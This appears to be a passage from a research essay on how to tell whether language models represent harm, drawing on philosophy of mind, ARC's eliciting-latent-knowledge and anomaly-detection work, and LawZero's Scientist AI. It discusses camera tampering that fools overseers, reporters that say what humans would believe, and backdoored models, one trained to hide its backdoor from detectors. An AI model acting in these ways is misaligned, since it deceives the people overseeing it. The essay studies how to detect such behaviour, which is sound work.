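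A similar distinction applies to supposing. If a story opens with an imagined case in which a nurse gave the wrong dose, that proposition should shape the model's predictions about the imagined case, but not its predictions once the story returns to the real ward. A proposition the model believes should shape both. How far a proposition's effects reach would be much better evidence of the model's attitude toward it than the strength of any one activation.

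### Does a proposition need a causal role?

This suggests a stronger claim, that a model represents a proposition only through its causal role. The claim is very plausible for attitudes, since whether a vector is a belief or a supposition depends on how the rest of the system responds to it. But the role can't be limited to effects at a particular moment. Chalmers points out that people believe Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Likewise, a model could store the proposition that warfarin is dangerous without using it in most texts, as long as it would use it when relevant.

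The best objection is that a state's causal role inside a predictor is too coarse to determine which proposition the state represents. In a model that predicts records, "the dose will harm her" has effects only by changing the probabilities of later entries. "The record will show harm" would change many of the same probabilities. If the two propositions had exactly the same causes and effects in the model, its causal structure could not determine which one a state represents.

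But the roles differ when harm goes unrecorded. Suppose the patient goes home with the tenfold dose and nothing is added to her chart for a month. A state that means "harm will be recorded this month" should switch off when the month ends without a diagnosis, while a state that means "the dose harmed her" should persist and lower the model's probability that she collects her next prescription or attends her next appointment. In a model trained on ordinary text, it might also raise the probability of a letter from her husband about her death. So a researcher can distinguish the two propositions by tracking a state past the point where a report of harm should have appeared.

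This works only if the harm leaves some trace in the data. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), which treats training text as the product of a structural causal model, calls a hidden variable "free" if two causal models fit the training data equally well but give it different values. The earlier trial is an example, since its results would be the same whether treatment affected nobody or killed half the patients and saved half. If nothing else in the data separates the two mechanisms, prediction training does not favor forming a state for one over the other. It seems better to accept that such a model has no definite view about who was harmed than to suppose that something other than causal role gives it one.

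A second objection concerns causes outside the model. According to Chalmers, on the most popular theories of content, what a state represents depends partly on its environment. Suppose two identical networks are trained, one on the records of real patients and the other on simulated records that happen to match them entry for entry. Their activations have the same roles within the network, but only the first network's training data came from real injuries. If the first represents harm to patients and the second does not, internal role is not enough to determine what a state represents. The objection does not defeat the claim if "causal role" includes the route from injuries to records to activations, as it does on the causal-role standard.

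Chalmers also allows for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states and would be the same in both networks. Narrow content is enough to predict what a model will output next. But a hospital that wants to withhold a dangerous prescription also needs the model's states to be connected to real patients, which examining the network alone cannot establish.

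## Attributing beliefs by the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system believes that a dose is harmful if attributing that belief to it, together with suitable other beliefs and desires, makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole. A model could therefore believe that an overdose endangers a patient even if no single variable in it stands for harm, which is the kind of internal state that probes and interventions are used to find.

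### Three kinds of interpreter

Lewis imagined someone trying to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words, using only facts about Karl as a physical system. Those facts include facts about Karl's brain, so an interpreter of this kind could study a network's activations. Davidson's interpreter relies only on behaviour, and so could study only the network's outputs. Chalmers's proposed thought-logging system would use internal facts, as Lewis's interpreter does.

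Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. He held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps to predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in their brains.

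### What makes one interpretation better

The bear might instead hibernate simply because the weather is cold. In a cold winter when food stays easy to find, a bear that hibernates because it expects food to run out should stay awake longer, while one that only responds to the cold should hibernate anyway. A good interpretation correctly predicts behaviour in new cases like this one.

A good explanation should also account for a lot of behaviour with few assumptions. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a language agent (a program that uses a language model to decide what to do) that planned a Valentine's Day party. The agent had many conversations that day, and little connects them except the party.

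Davidson added a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer interpretations that make a person's beliefs mostly true and consistent. Without it, one could say that a nurse who checks every dose wants to poison her patients and believes that checking doses will poison them. This interpretation fits her behaviour, but it makes her wrong about nearly everything in her job.

Predictive accuracy can't be the only standard for choosing an explanation, because a full calculation of a network's activations predicts its output exactly and would always be more accurate than an explanation in terms of beliefs. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations often predict better, but argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are still useful because people can understand them and they provide reasons and generalisations. For example, "the model believes warfarin overdoses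 are dangerous" explains its output on thousands of patient charts that may have only the dose in common.

### A giant lookup table

Interpretationism and the causal-role standard disagree most sharply about a lookup table with a row for every possible chart. If the table's probabilities exactly match those of a well-trained records model, an interpreter who uses only behaviour has to attribute the same beliefs to both. On the causal-role standard, the table doesn't represent bleeding or harm, because no state plays the same causal role in different rows. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

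An interpreter who knows all the physical facts can see how the table works, but still has to decide whether that matters. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the system. A researcher might be able to make the network treat overdoses as harmless by editing one state, and so change its predictions for every chart with an overdose. In the table, she would have to rewrite the row for each of those charts.

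The two views can also disagree about real networks. If a language model does arithmetic with many narrow rules, it may have no single state that represents the proposition that 226 − 68 is 158. An interpretationist can still say that the model believes this proposition if its answers to this and related questions are consistent.

Nobody can build the complete table or observe a network's predictions for every possible chart, so an interpreter always has to guess the rest of the network's behaviour from a sample. Knowing whether the network stores separate rules or uses a shared variable helps with that guess, so even someone who thinks that belief depends only on behaviour has a reason to look inside the network.

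### Reliable and falsified records

Suppose a text predictor gives a probability of 0.90 that a ward will record a patient as "discharged well". A tenfold dose of warfarin then appears in her chart, and the probability falls to 0.50. One explanation is that the model believes the dose is harmful. Another is that it has learned how charts with such an entry usually continue, and has no beliefs about the patient.

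To separate these explanations, a researcher needs cases where the chart is wrong about what the patient took. The ward's own verdict is a poor measure in such cases, because staff who hide an overdose may also write "discharged well". A better measure is a blood test at another hospital two days later. In the invented figures below, the text also includes a pharmacy log that shows how much warfarin the patient really received:

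| Dose in the ward's chart | Dose she received | Probability of a normal blood test, if the model takes the overdose to be harmful | Probability of a normal blood test, if it follows the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Usual (falsified) | Tenfold | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Tenfold (falsified) | Usual | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The two explanations give opposite predictions when the records are falsified but the same predictions when they are reliable, so no number of reliable records could distinguish between them.

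The researcher can also vary how trustworthy the chart seems. If r is the probability that an entry of a tenfold dose is true, a model that takes the dose to be harmful should predict:

P(normal test) = r × 0.20 + (1 − r) × 0.90

This gives 0.24 when r is 0.95, 0.55 when r is 0.5 and 0.83 when r is 0.1. A model that follows the chart would give 0.20 each time.

A sceptic could reply that the pharmacy log is a record too, and that the model has merely learned to trust logs over charts. To test this, the researcher should vary the source of the evidence. In one text the log might be false and a nurse's private message true. In another, the only clue might be that the nurse who signed for the dose was on holiday. If the model keeps making the right predictions, the sceptic needs either a new rule for each kind of clue or a single rule that covers them all. A single rule would have to include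 inferring what the patient took, what that would do to her, and then what people would write about it, so the sceptic's explanation would include the belief it was supposed to replace.

Failure would be harder to interpret. A model might treat the dose as harmful but fail to detect that the chart is false, especially if its training text contained few falsified charts. The researcher could check this by also measuring the probability the model gives to a later finding that the patient took the tenfold dose.

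Success would show that the model believes the dose affects blood clotting, which is only part of believing it is harmful. Harm also depends on what would have happened to the patient on her usual dose, so a fuller test would replace the blood test with an inquest's finding on that question. If the harm leaves no trace in any text, only an interpreter with access to the network's internal states might be able to choose between the two explanations.

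Chalmers asks whether the attitudes of language models trained only on prediction are mainly about words or also about the world. He finds the question tricky but thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

### Do language models have beliefs and intentions?

Most of this debate concerns chatbots. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. They argue that this idea can explain why a model's new sentences have meaning, because the sentences may inherit it from human text. New reference is harder to explain. For example, a model might coin a name for a rash that nobody has described before and keep using it for that rash, even though no earlier writer had connected the two.

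If the model has beliefs and intentions, it could refer to the rash as a person would. Interpretationists hold that a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists can therefore easily accept that the model has them. The view does not require consciousness, so even very simple creatures could have beliefs and intentions.

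In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Interpretationists would dispute the second premise, because they think whether a model has such intentions depends on how well those intentions explain its behaviour.

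Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both inner representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. That leaves open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them. Chalmers does not think unreliable answers rule out beliefs. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief, and if its answer changes with the wording of the question, it may be making different judgements at different times.

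Beliefs and desires are harder to attribute to base models than to chatbots. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people have reasons for asking and answering questions, such as wanting to know something, and asks which beliefs and desires, if any, would explain a model's replies. A chatbot usually answers a question, but a base model may continue it with more questions if the text looks like an exam paper, so a desire to inform is a poor explanation of the base model's output.

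A base model's beliefs cannot simply be those of the writers whose texts it continues, because those writers disagree, for example about whether bloodletting works. It is more plausible to attribute to the model a belief that helps explain its predictions whoever is writing, such as the belief that losing blood weakens patients.

### When the simplest explanation is wrong

Simplicity is an attractive way to choose between interpretations, but it does not determine what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's entire policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, and also knows her environment. The observer explains the policy with two things:

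- a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases

The explanation fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits with some planner, since a planner could ignore the rewards and produce π regardless. Here are five explanations of the nurse who checks every dose:

| Planner | Reward function |
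|---|---|
| Mostly rational, with ordinary human biases | Values the patients' safety |
| Ignores rewards and always produces her policy | Gives 0 to everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else |
| Does the opposite of what the mostly rational planner would do with the same rewards | Values harm to the patients |

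Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The second, third and fourth explanations need little more than a description of the policy itself. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so these three are close to the shortest possible. The last explanation is the first with two signs reversed, so it is about as simple. These results assume a programming language in which the basic steps are short, since one could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

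They also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. They conclude that people who interpret each other successfully must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that they cannot get these assumptions from observation alone.

The theorem is about actions and rewards, so it does not directly apply to a model that only predicts. One could treat each probability as an action, but the result would then be about the model's goals, such as predicting well or badly. A similar argument applies to its beliefs. If a model gives a bleed a probability of 0.8, it might have a credence of 0.8 and output that number, or have a credence of 0.2 and output one minus that number. The second explanation takes only slightly longer to state.

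The principle of charity favours the direct reading, because that reading makes the model's beliefs mostly accurate. It helps less in the overdose case, because "the dose harms her" and "her record will describe harm" are equally accurate when every record is reliable. The interpreter still needs the falsified charts to choose between them.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Behaviour reveals more if the agent is good at reaching many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal and then choose actions. They assume that:

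- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully
- the probabilities of moving between states do not change
- the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, a researcher can estimate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a pump jams with an unknown probability each time the agent starts it. The researcher lets the agent either press button A and then aim for at most k jams in ten starts, or press button B and then aim for more than k. The button it presses shows which result it is more likely to achieve.

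If the pump jams 30% of the time, the chance of at most two jams is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses B when k is 2 and A when k is 3, and the researcher can infer a probability of roughly 0.3 without watching the pump. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the general limit on the error is:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The method also worked well in a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything.

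The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses a world model. On the causal-role standard, showing this use would still need a separate test.

A purely predictive model receives no goals and chooses no actions, so the theorem does not apply to it. Richens and colleagues also prove that a researcher can recover nothing about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step. Next-token prediction also concerns only the next step, but a predictor outputs probabilities instead of a single choice. If its probabilities are accurate, they form a model of what the next entry will be, but they don't show whether the predictor also has a model of the patient.

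Someone could turn a predictor into an agent by having it continue the diary of a person who pursues whatever goals the user specifies. If this agent met the theorem's conditions, its choices would reveal a world model. But that model would contain only the probability of each outcome after each action, which is often not enough to tell whom a treatment harmed.

### What behaviour reveals about beliefs in harm

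Bellot and colleagues study what an observer can learn about an AI's beliefs from its decisions and their outcomes. They assume the AI behaves as if it had a structural causal model and chose whatever has the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in its training environment.

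Several causal models may fit these observations. In one of the paper's examples, an AI chooses between two treatments. The first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one causal model that fits the earlier data, the first treatment now works for 20% and the second for 80%. In another, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will prefer, because its past behaviour fits both models.

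Bellot and colleagues also derive limits on how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause, using the counterfactual definition and outcomes that are either good (1) or bad (0). However, the formula in the paper conflicts with its own definition. If patients always did well under either decision, the formula would give an expected harm of at least 1, while the definition gives 0. Working from the definition instead, the limits are:

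max{0, G₀ − G} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{G₀, 1 − G}

G is the share of patients who do well after the decision, and G₀ is the share who do well after the default. Kallus found the same range for the share of people a change harms. With the survival rates from the earlier warfarin example, a grounded AI must put the expected harm of the tenfold dose between 0.15 and 0.20.

These limits on harm do not depend on how the AI chooses, so they could apply to a predictor that was grounded and had a structural causal model. Prediction training guarantees neither condition. If the charts contained only treatments and outcomes, a predictor that met both conditions could make the same predictions whatever value within these limits it assigned to the harm.

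## Locating a concept by explaining the model's own predictions

When a model's predictions don't show what the model represents as having happened to a patient, its internal computation still might. Researchers could train the model to report what it has inferred, or they could explain why it makes its predictions and check whether harm is part of the explanation. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied both approaches.

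### A reporter that learns the wrong lesson

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted images people would rate best. Some actions might tamper with the camera, so that the images look fine even though the diamond is gone. A predictor that forecasts those images correctly has presumably taken the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the predictor to report facts like this that the camera doesn't show.

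The obvious solution is to train a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions. People can label only the easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and two very different reporters fit those labels:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's states into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, this reporter looks up where the diamond is.
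- A human simulator takes only the actions and the images, including the predicted ones, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In easy cases people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them. Preferring simple reporters may not help, because translating from a very large predictor could take more computation than imitating a person's conclusions.

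The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose a nurse gives the warfarin patient ten times her usual dose, records the usual dose and swaps her blood sample for a healthy person's. A direct translator would report the overdose and the bleed, while a human simulator would report that she is fine, because anyone reading the chart would think so.

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because questions about it are straightforward. The question "Did the dose harm her?" is not straightforward, because the answer depends on how she would have fared without it. Even a direct translator might find no variable in the predictor that corresponds to that comparison.

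### Two sensors and a glider

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the game of life to illustrate a way to locate a concept without labelling examples of it. The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or empty. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and an empty cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal.

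Some scientists who know none of this observe two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists observe this pattern on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, although they don't know what it looks like.

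The scientists train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. The model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the two sensors detect. It reproduces the excess of A-B patterns, so the scientists look for an argument that explains why.

The simplest argument treats every cell as independent. It predicts that the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. It also makes the sensors independent, so it leaves the excess unexplained. A better argument adds a chain of events:

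1. The starting grid contains a glider at a given place with a probability of about 0.004%. (A glider passes through four shapes, each with five live cells, and 4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.004%.)
2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, it passes through A and then, 25 cells and 100 steps later, through B.

This predicts A-B patterns on about 0.004% of timesteps, 40 times the rate under independence but less than half the observed rate. The estimate is rough because it leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the debris in their way.

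"Glider" can now mean whatever explains the correlation in this argument. To check a new A-B pattern, the scientists look at the model's run. If the five cells appeared and the path was clear, a glider caused the pattern. Otherwise, it was a coincidence or had some other cause. The aim is for a computer to do this check even when the explanation is too long for anyone to understand. The explanation has to follow the model's own computation, unlike an interpretation based on outward behaviour.

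The example depends on a model that simulates the grid. Another model might have learned only that B is more likely to fire 100 steps after A. It could reproduce the excess just as well, but an explanation of its predictions would include that rule and not a glider. The rule would apply to every A-B pattern, whatever its cause. The method can find a concept only if something corresponding to that concept helps produce the model's predictions.

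### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault. Mechanistic anomaly detection means explaining why a model usually makes a particular prediction, then testing whether the same explanation holds in a new case. If the camera normally shows the diamond because light reflects off a stable object, that explanation fails when a robber has replaced the diamond with a fake, even if the image is identical.

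A model can make the same prediction for different reasons. In the Game of Life, suppose gliders produce A-B patterns on 0.004% of timesteps, coincidences on 0.0001%, and acorns, a pattern that spreads outwards, on 0.000001%. An explanation that listed all three would count every A-B pattern as a glider. The scientists can exclude coincidences by explaining the correlation between the sensors rather than the A-B pattern itself, because coincidences add nothing to the correlation. To exclude acorns, they can accept any explanation that accounts for at least 99.9% of the correlation. If gliders account for 99.99%, an explanation without acorns meets this threshold, so the scientists flag any A-B pattern produced by an acorn as possibly not a glider.

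Stated generally, suppose reasons 1 to N produce a prediction with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set of reasons S is plausibly good if

Σ pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ pₖ over all N reasons

where ε is somewhat larger than the share of cases with a bad reason, such as tampering. A new case passes only if every plausibly good set covers it. Here are some invented reasons why a model might predict normal blood tests for patients on warfarin:

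| Reason for the normal test | Share of cases | Flagged if ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The patient took her usual dose | 99.90% | 99.90% |
| She took an overdose and received an antidote | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| She took an overdose and someone swapped the sample | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With ε at 0.05%, the method flags the swapped sample and accepts the antidote. With ε at 0.2% it flags both, and at 0.005% it accepts both. The researcher therefore needs to know roughly how common falsified tests are, and falsified tests have to be rarer than any legitimate reason she wants to accept. If the training data contained no antidotes, the method would treat a patient saved by an antidote like a patient with a swapped sample at any ε.

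The same problem arises with glider guns, patterns that emit a stream of gliders. An argument based on gliders forming by chance in the starting grid does not cover a glider from a gun. An anomaly detector can reasonably flag such a glider, but the scientists wanted a glider detector.

The proposed solution is to look for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings, which is the glider passing through A, and ignore how the glider arose. The scientists search for explanations that account for both the correlation in the training data and each sensor's firing in the new case. Any such explanation should include the fact that a glider passing through A goes on to reach B, and the fact that one passed through A this time. Together these facts explain the new pattern, whether or not a gun produced the glider. If two separate gliders had hit A and B, an explanation could account for each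 firing without accounting for their timing, so the scientists would flag the case.

For the patient, the two observations might be a normal blood test and a nurse's note that she is walking unaided. If an antidote saved her, her normal clotting explains both. If someone swapped the sample and forged the note, an explanation can include each forgery separately. It doesn't need forgery to explain why tests and notes usually agree, because honest records explain that. This works in principle even if one person forged both. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether it will work in practice, partly because a correlation is a fact about many cases, and it is unclear what it means to explain one in a single case.

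A detector might also exploit the fact that removing half the steps of a forgery tends to leave records that contradict each other, whereas removing half of a treatment leaves the patient sicker but the records consistent. But a colleague correcting someone else's forgeries would also leave contradictory records if she stopped halfway.

Another problem is that almost any argument can be split into special cases. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients were born on 29 February. An explanation restricted to everyone else would still account for more than 99.9% of normal blood tests, so at that threshold the method would flag every patient with that birthday. Any other rare feature could be used in the same way, and every case has some. One possible remedy is to start from a single argument that never mentions birthdays and allow only parts of it. Another is to count a case as covered whenever the steps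 of the argument hold for it, even if the argument was stated for other patients. Both remedies need a precise definition of an explanation and its parts.

### Whether harm is a common cause

To apply the method to harm, a researcher has to choose which correlated observations harm should explain. Injuries, complaints and lost abilities tend to occur together, but different pairs of observations point to different causes:

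| Observations that occur together | Likely latest common cause | Where it differs from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood count and faintness | The bleed | She might have bled on her usual dose too |
| Complaint and claim for compensation | Her family's belief that the hospital harmed her | The family may be wrong, or may never find out |
| Needing help on the stairs and stopping work | Loss of strength | Age or an earlier illness may be responsible |
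| Low blood count and complaint | The bleed | Her family may complain about a bleed that nobody could have prevented |

On the comparative account, harm itself is not the common cause in any of these pairs, because the good health she would have had on the usual dose never happened and so caused nothing.

Explaining the correlation between an act and an outcome, such as overdoses and deaths, would not supply the default that the comparative account needs. The explanation would be that too much warfarin stops blood from clotting and that patients then bleed to death. That explains the deaths in both inquest stories equally well, although only one of the patients would otherwise have survived the night. The method would therefore sort cases by what brought about the bad outcome, much as causal accounts of harm do.

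The facts behind the comparison do have effects. A weak heart that would have killed the patient anyway may show up in earlier tests, and a good explanation of the model's predictions might include both the heart and the drug. A researcher could then calculate how she would have fared on her usual dose, but that calculation would be the researcher's addition unless the model also performed it. On this evidence, harm is better understood as a judgement about common causes, such as injury and lost strength, than as one of those causes.

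Judgements can also be common causes, especially in text. A coroner who concludes that an overdose shortened a woman's life may write that it harmed her, criticise the pharmacist and recommend new labels. The coroner's conclusion is the latest common cause of those sentences. A search for what explains how people write about harm would probably find writers' opinions, which is what a human simulator reports.

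A more promising target may be the absence of harm. The Alignment Research Center uses gliders as a stand-in for "safe and happy humans", and a monitor could check whether a patient's signs of health have their usual common cause. It would not need a list of possible harms, so it might catch one that nobody had thought of. For example, an AI asked to move a man across a room might kill him and build a perfect copy on the other side. People normally look the same after a move because they are still the same people. The copy would pass every examination for a different reason, so the monitor should flag it. However, the monitor would also raise many false alarms over new treatments, and it would miss a patient's week of pain if the pain changed none of the signs it checks.

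### Would a general solution achieve too much?

There is an argument that no general method for finding concepts could be both safe and useful. Call a method an automated ontology identifier if it takes a predictor and a set of correctly labelled easy cases and produces a reporter with two properties:

- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
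- Generalisation: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Suppose the question is whether a patient is unharmed. Every new "yes" is correct, so one can add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly, even though it started from a small set of uncontroversial labels.

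This seems too good to be true, because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people value. Suppose a surgeon could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would have healthy organs but would starve, because it could not digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would change nothing its owner cares about. Getting both cases right would require information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, which the easy labels did not contain.

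One reply is that the argument assumes its conclusion, since its premises are that every case has a correct answer and that the method can always extend its reach without error. Even with these premises, the argument doesn't show that the method eventually covers every case. If the easy set covers doses up to 10 times the usual one, successive rounds might extend it to 11, then 11.5, then 11.75, and never reach 12.

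Another reply is that the reporter can refuse to answer unclear questions. A system choosing between plans needs only some plans that clearly keep the diamond safe, and it can avoid the rest. Defenders of the argument answer that knowing when to refuse also requires knowing what people value, since it means recognising that mirror-imaging a dog is risky while turning it round is not.

The replies are convincing for diamonds, because hard cases about diamonds are unusual and a planner can avoid them. They are less convincing for harm, because hospitals face hard cases every day, such as whether a treatment harms a patient by prolonging her life in constant pain. The answer depends on values, but a monitor that gave no answer to such questions would be no help in many of the cases that matter. A reporter that answered only narrower questions, such as which dose she took and whether she bled,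 would avoid much of this difficulty.

### Progress since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on the more basic problem of explaining networks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. On average over networks with random weights, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the estimate must account for. The researcher also writes that mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

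The center's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding one for a neural network is practical. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what people observe, as in the glider example, but says the center has done little on this recently.

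*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem of what an explanation of limited size should leave out. The explanation would have to cover an AI's hidden plans, which barely affect its performance, without also covering countless other things that affect it just as little. Harm that rarely appears in the records would be easy to leave out for the same reason. A commenter who had rejoined ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.

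In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler anomaly detectors, which look for unusual internal activity and do not need a full explanation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names like Alice and then had to pick out Bob-like behaviour on hard questions.

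On arithmetic, the detectors' average AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 across tasks and models. On judging a text's sentiment, it was 0.53 for Llama and 0.49 for Mistral, about the same as guessing, although Llama had clearly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked on every task and model. Using many names instead of just Alice and Bob also made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that detectors in the original version were partly recognising the name.

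Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, came closer to asking whether a prediction has its usual reason. They made many small random changes to a network's weights and recorded how the loss changed on trusted examples and on a new input, using the model's own answer as the label for the new input. If the model handles both in the same way, the losses should rise and fall together:

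score = average over trusted examples z of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(new input)

A low score suggests an unusual mechanism. The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.98, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It also detected every case in a model that the researchers had trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

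These are strong results, but a backdoor is easier to detect than a falsified chart. The researchers trained each backdoor into the model as a separate rule, whereas a predictor may use much the same knowledge of hospitals to forecast an honest note and a dishonest one. The method also needs trusted examples in which the model reasons normally; correct answers alone are not enough. In image models it separated unfamiliar but harmless pictures from ordinary ones, so in a hospital it might flag a patient who recovers because of a new drug. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a more basic gap in the usual tools for taking networks apart, which find active features but not the mechanisms that connect them.

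*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the reporter. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. It then asks the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. But if even the best evaluators in training relied on charts, the model could equally extrapolate to the answers of a very careful chart reader, who would still conclude that the patient with the swapped blood sample is well.

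## Training a predictor to estimate whether harm will occur

A reporter can learn to answer as a careful reader of the patient's chart would, because its training data do not separate what happened from what people wrote. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to separate the two before training begins. Users of its proposed system, the Scientist AI, would state a proposition in words, such as "the dose harmed the patient", and ask for its probability, so nobody would need to search a network for the proposition.

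*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes an estimator that assigns probabilities to statements and a generator that proposes explanations for the estimator to assess. The estimator receives no reward for the effects of its answers. Its training still differs from a base model's, because it learns from statements that are true or false and must also assign probabilities to statements that no record confirms.

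### From "X said that p" to the probability of p

The first step is to rewrite the training data as statements that are true even when their authors were wrong. LawZero calls this contextualization. In the 2026 paper on the design, Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record:

- A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement.
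- A communication act says that a named source said something, and gives the place and time.

Most text is recorded as a communication act. A nurse's entry "gave the usual dose" becomes "the nurse wrote on 3 May that she gave the usual dose", which is true even if she gave ten times as much. For a measurement such as a blood test, the factual record should say only that the machine read an INR of 1.1 for the tube with the patient's name on it, because "the patient's INR was 1.1" is false if someone swapped the sample.

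Next, the truth of each claim becomes a latent variable. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed p, the generator must include "p is true" among the possible explanations. Nobody labels p as true or false, but the estimator must give it a probability to help explain why the person made the claim. The person's intentions may also be part of the explanation.

The estimator's answer, Q(y | x), approximates P(y | x, D), the probability of a statement y given a context x and the whole dataset D. It can answer at once or use statements from the generator. Suppose the query is whether a patient will bleed within a week, and the generator proposes "she took the tenfold dose". If the estimator gives that statement a probability of 0.3, and a bleed 0.25 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false, then:

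Q(bleed) = 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.089

The explanation is in words, so a person can read which statements the answer depended on. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator judges whatever the generator proposes. But the estimator's judgments don't reveal an explanation that the generator left out.

### Three claims and one measurement

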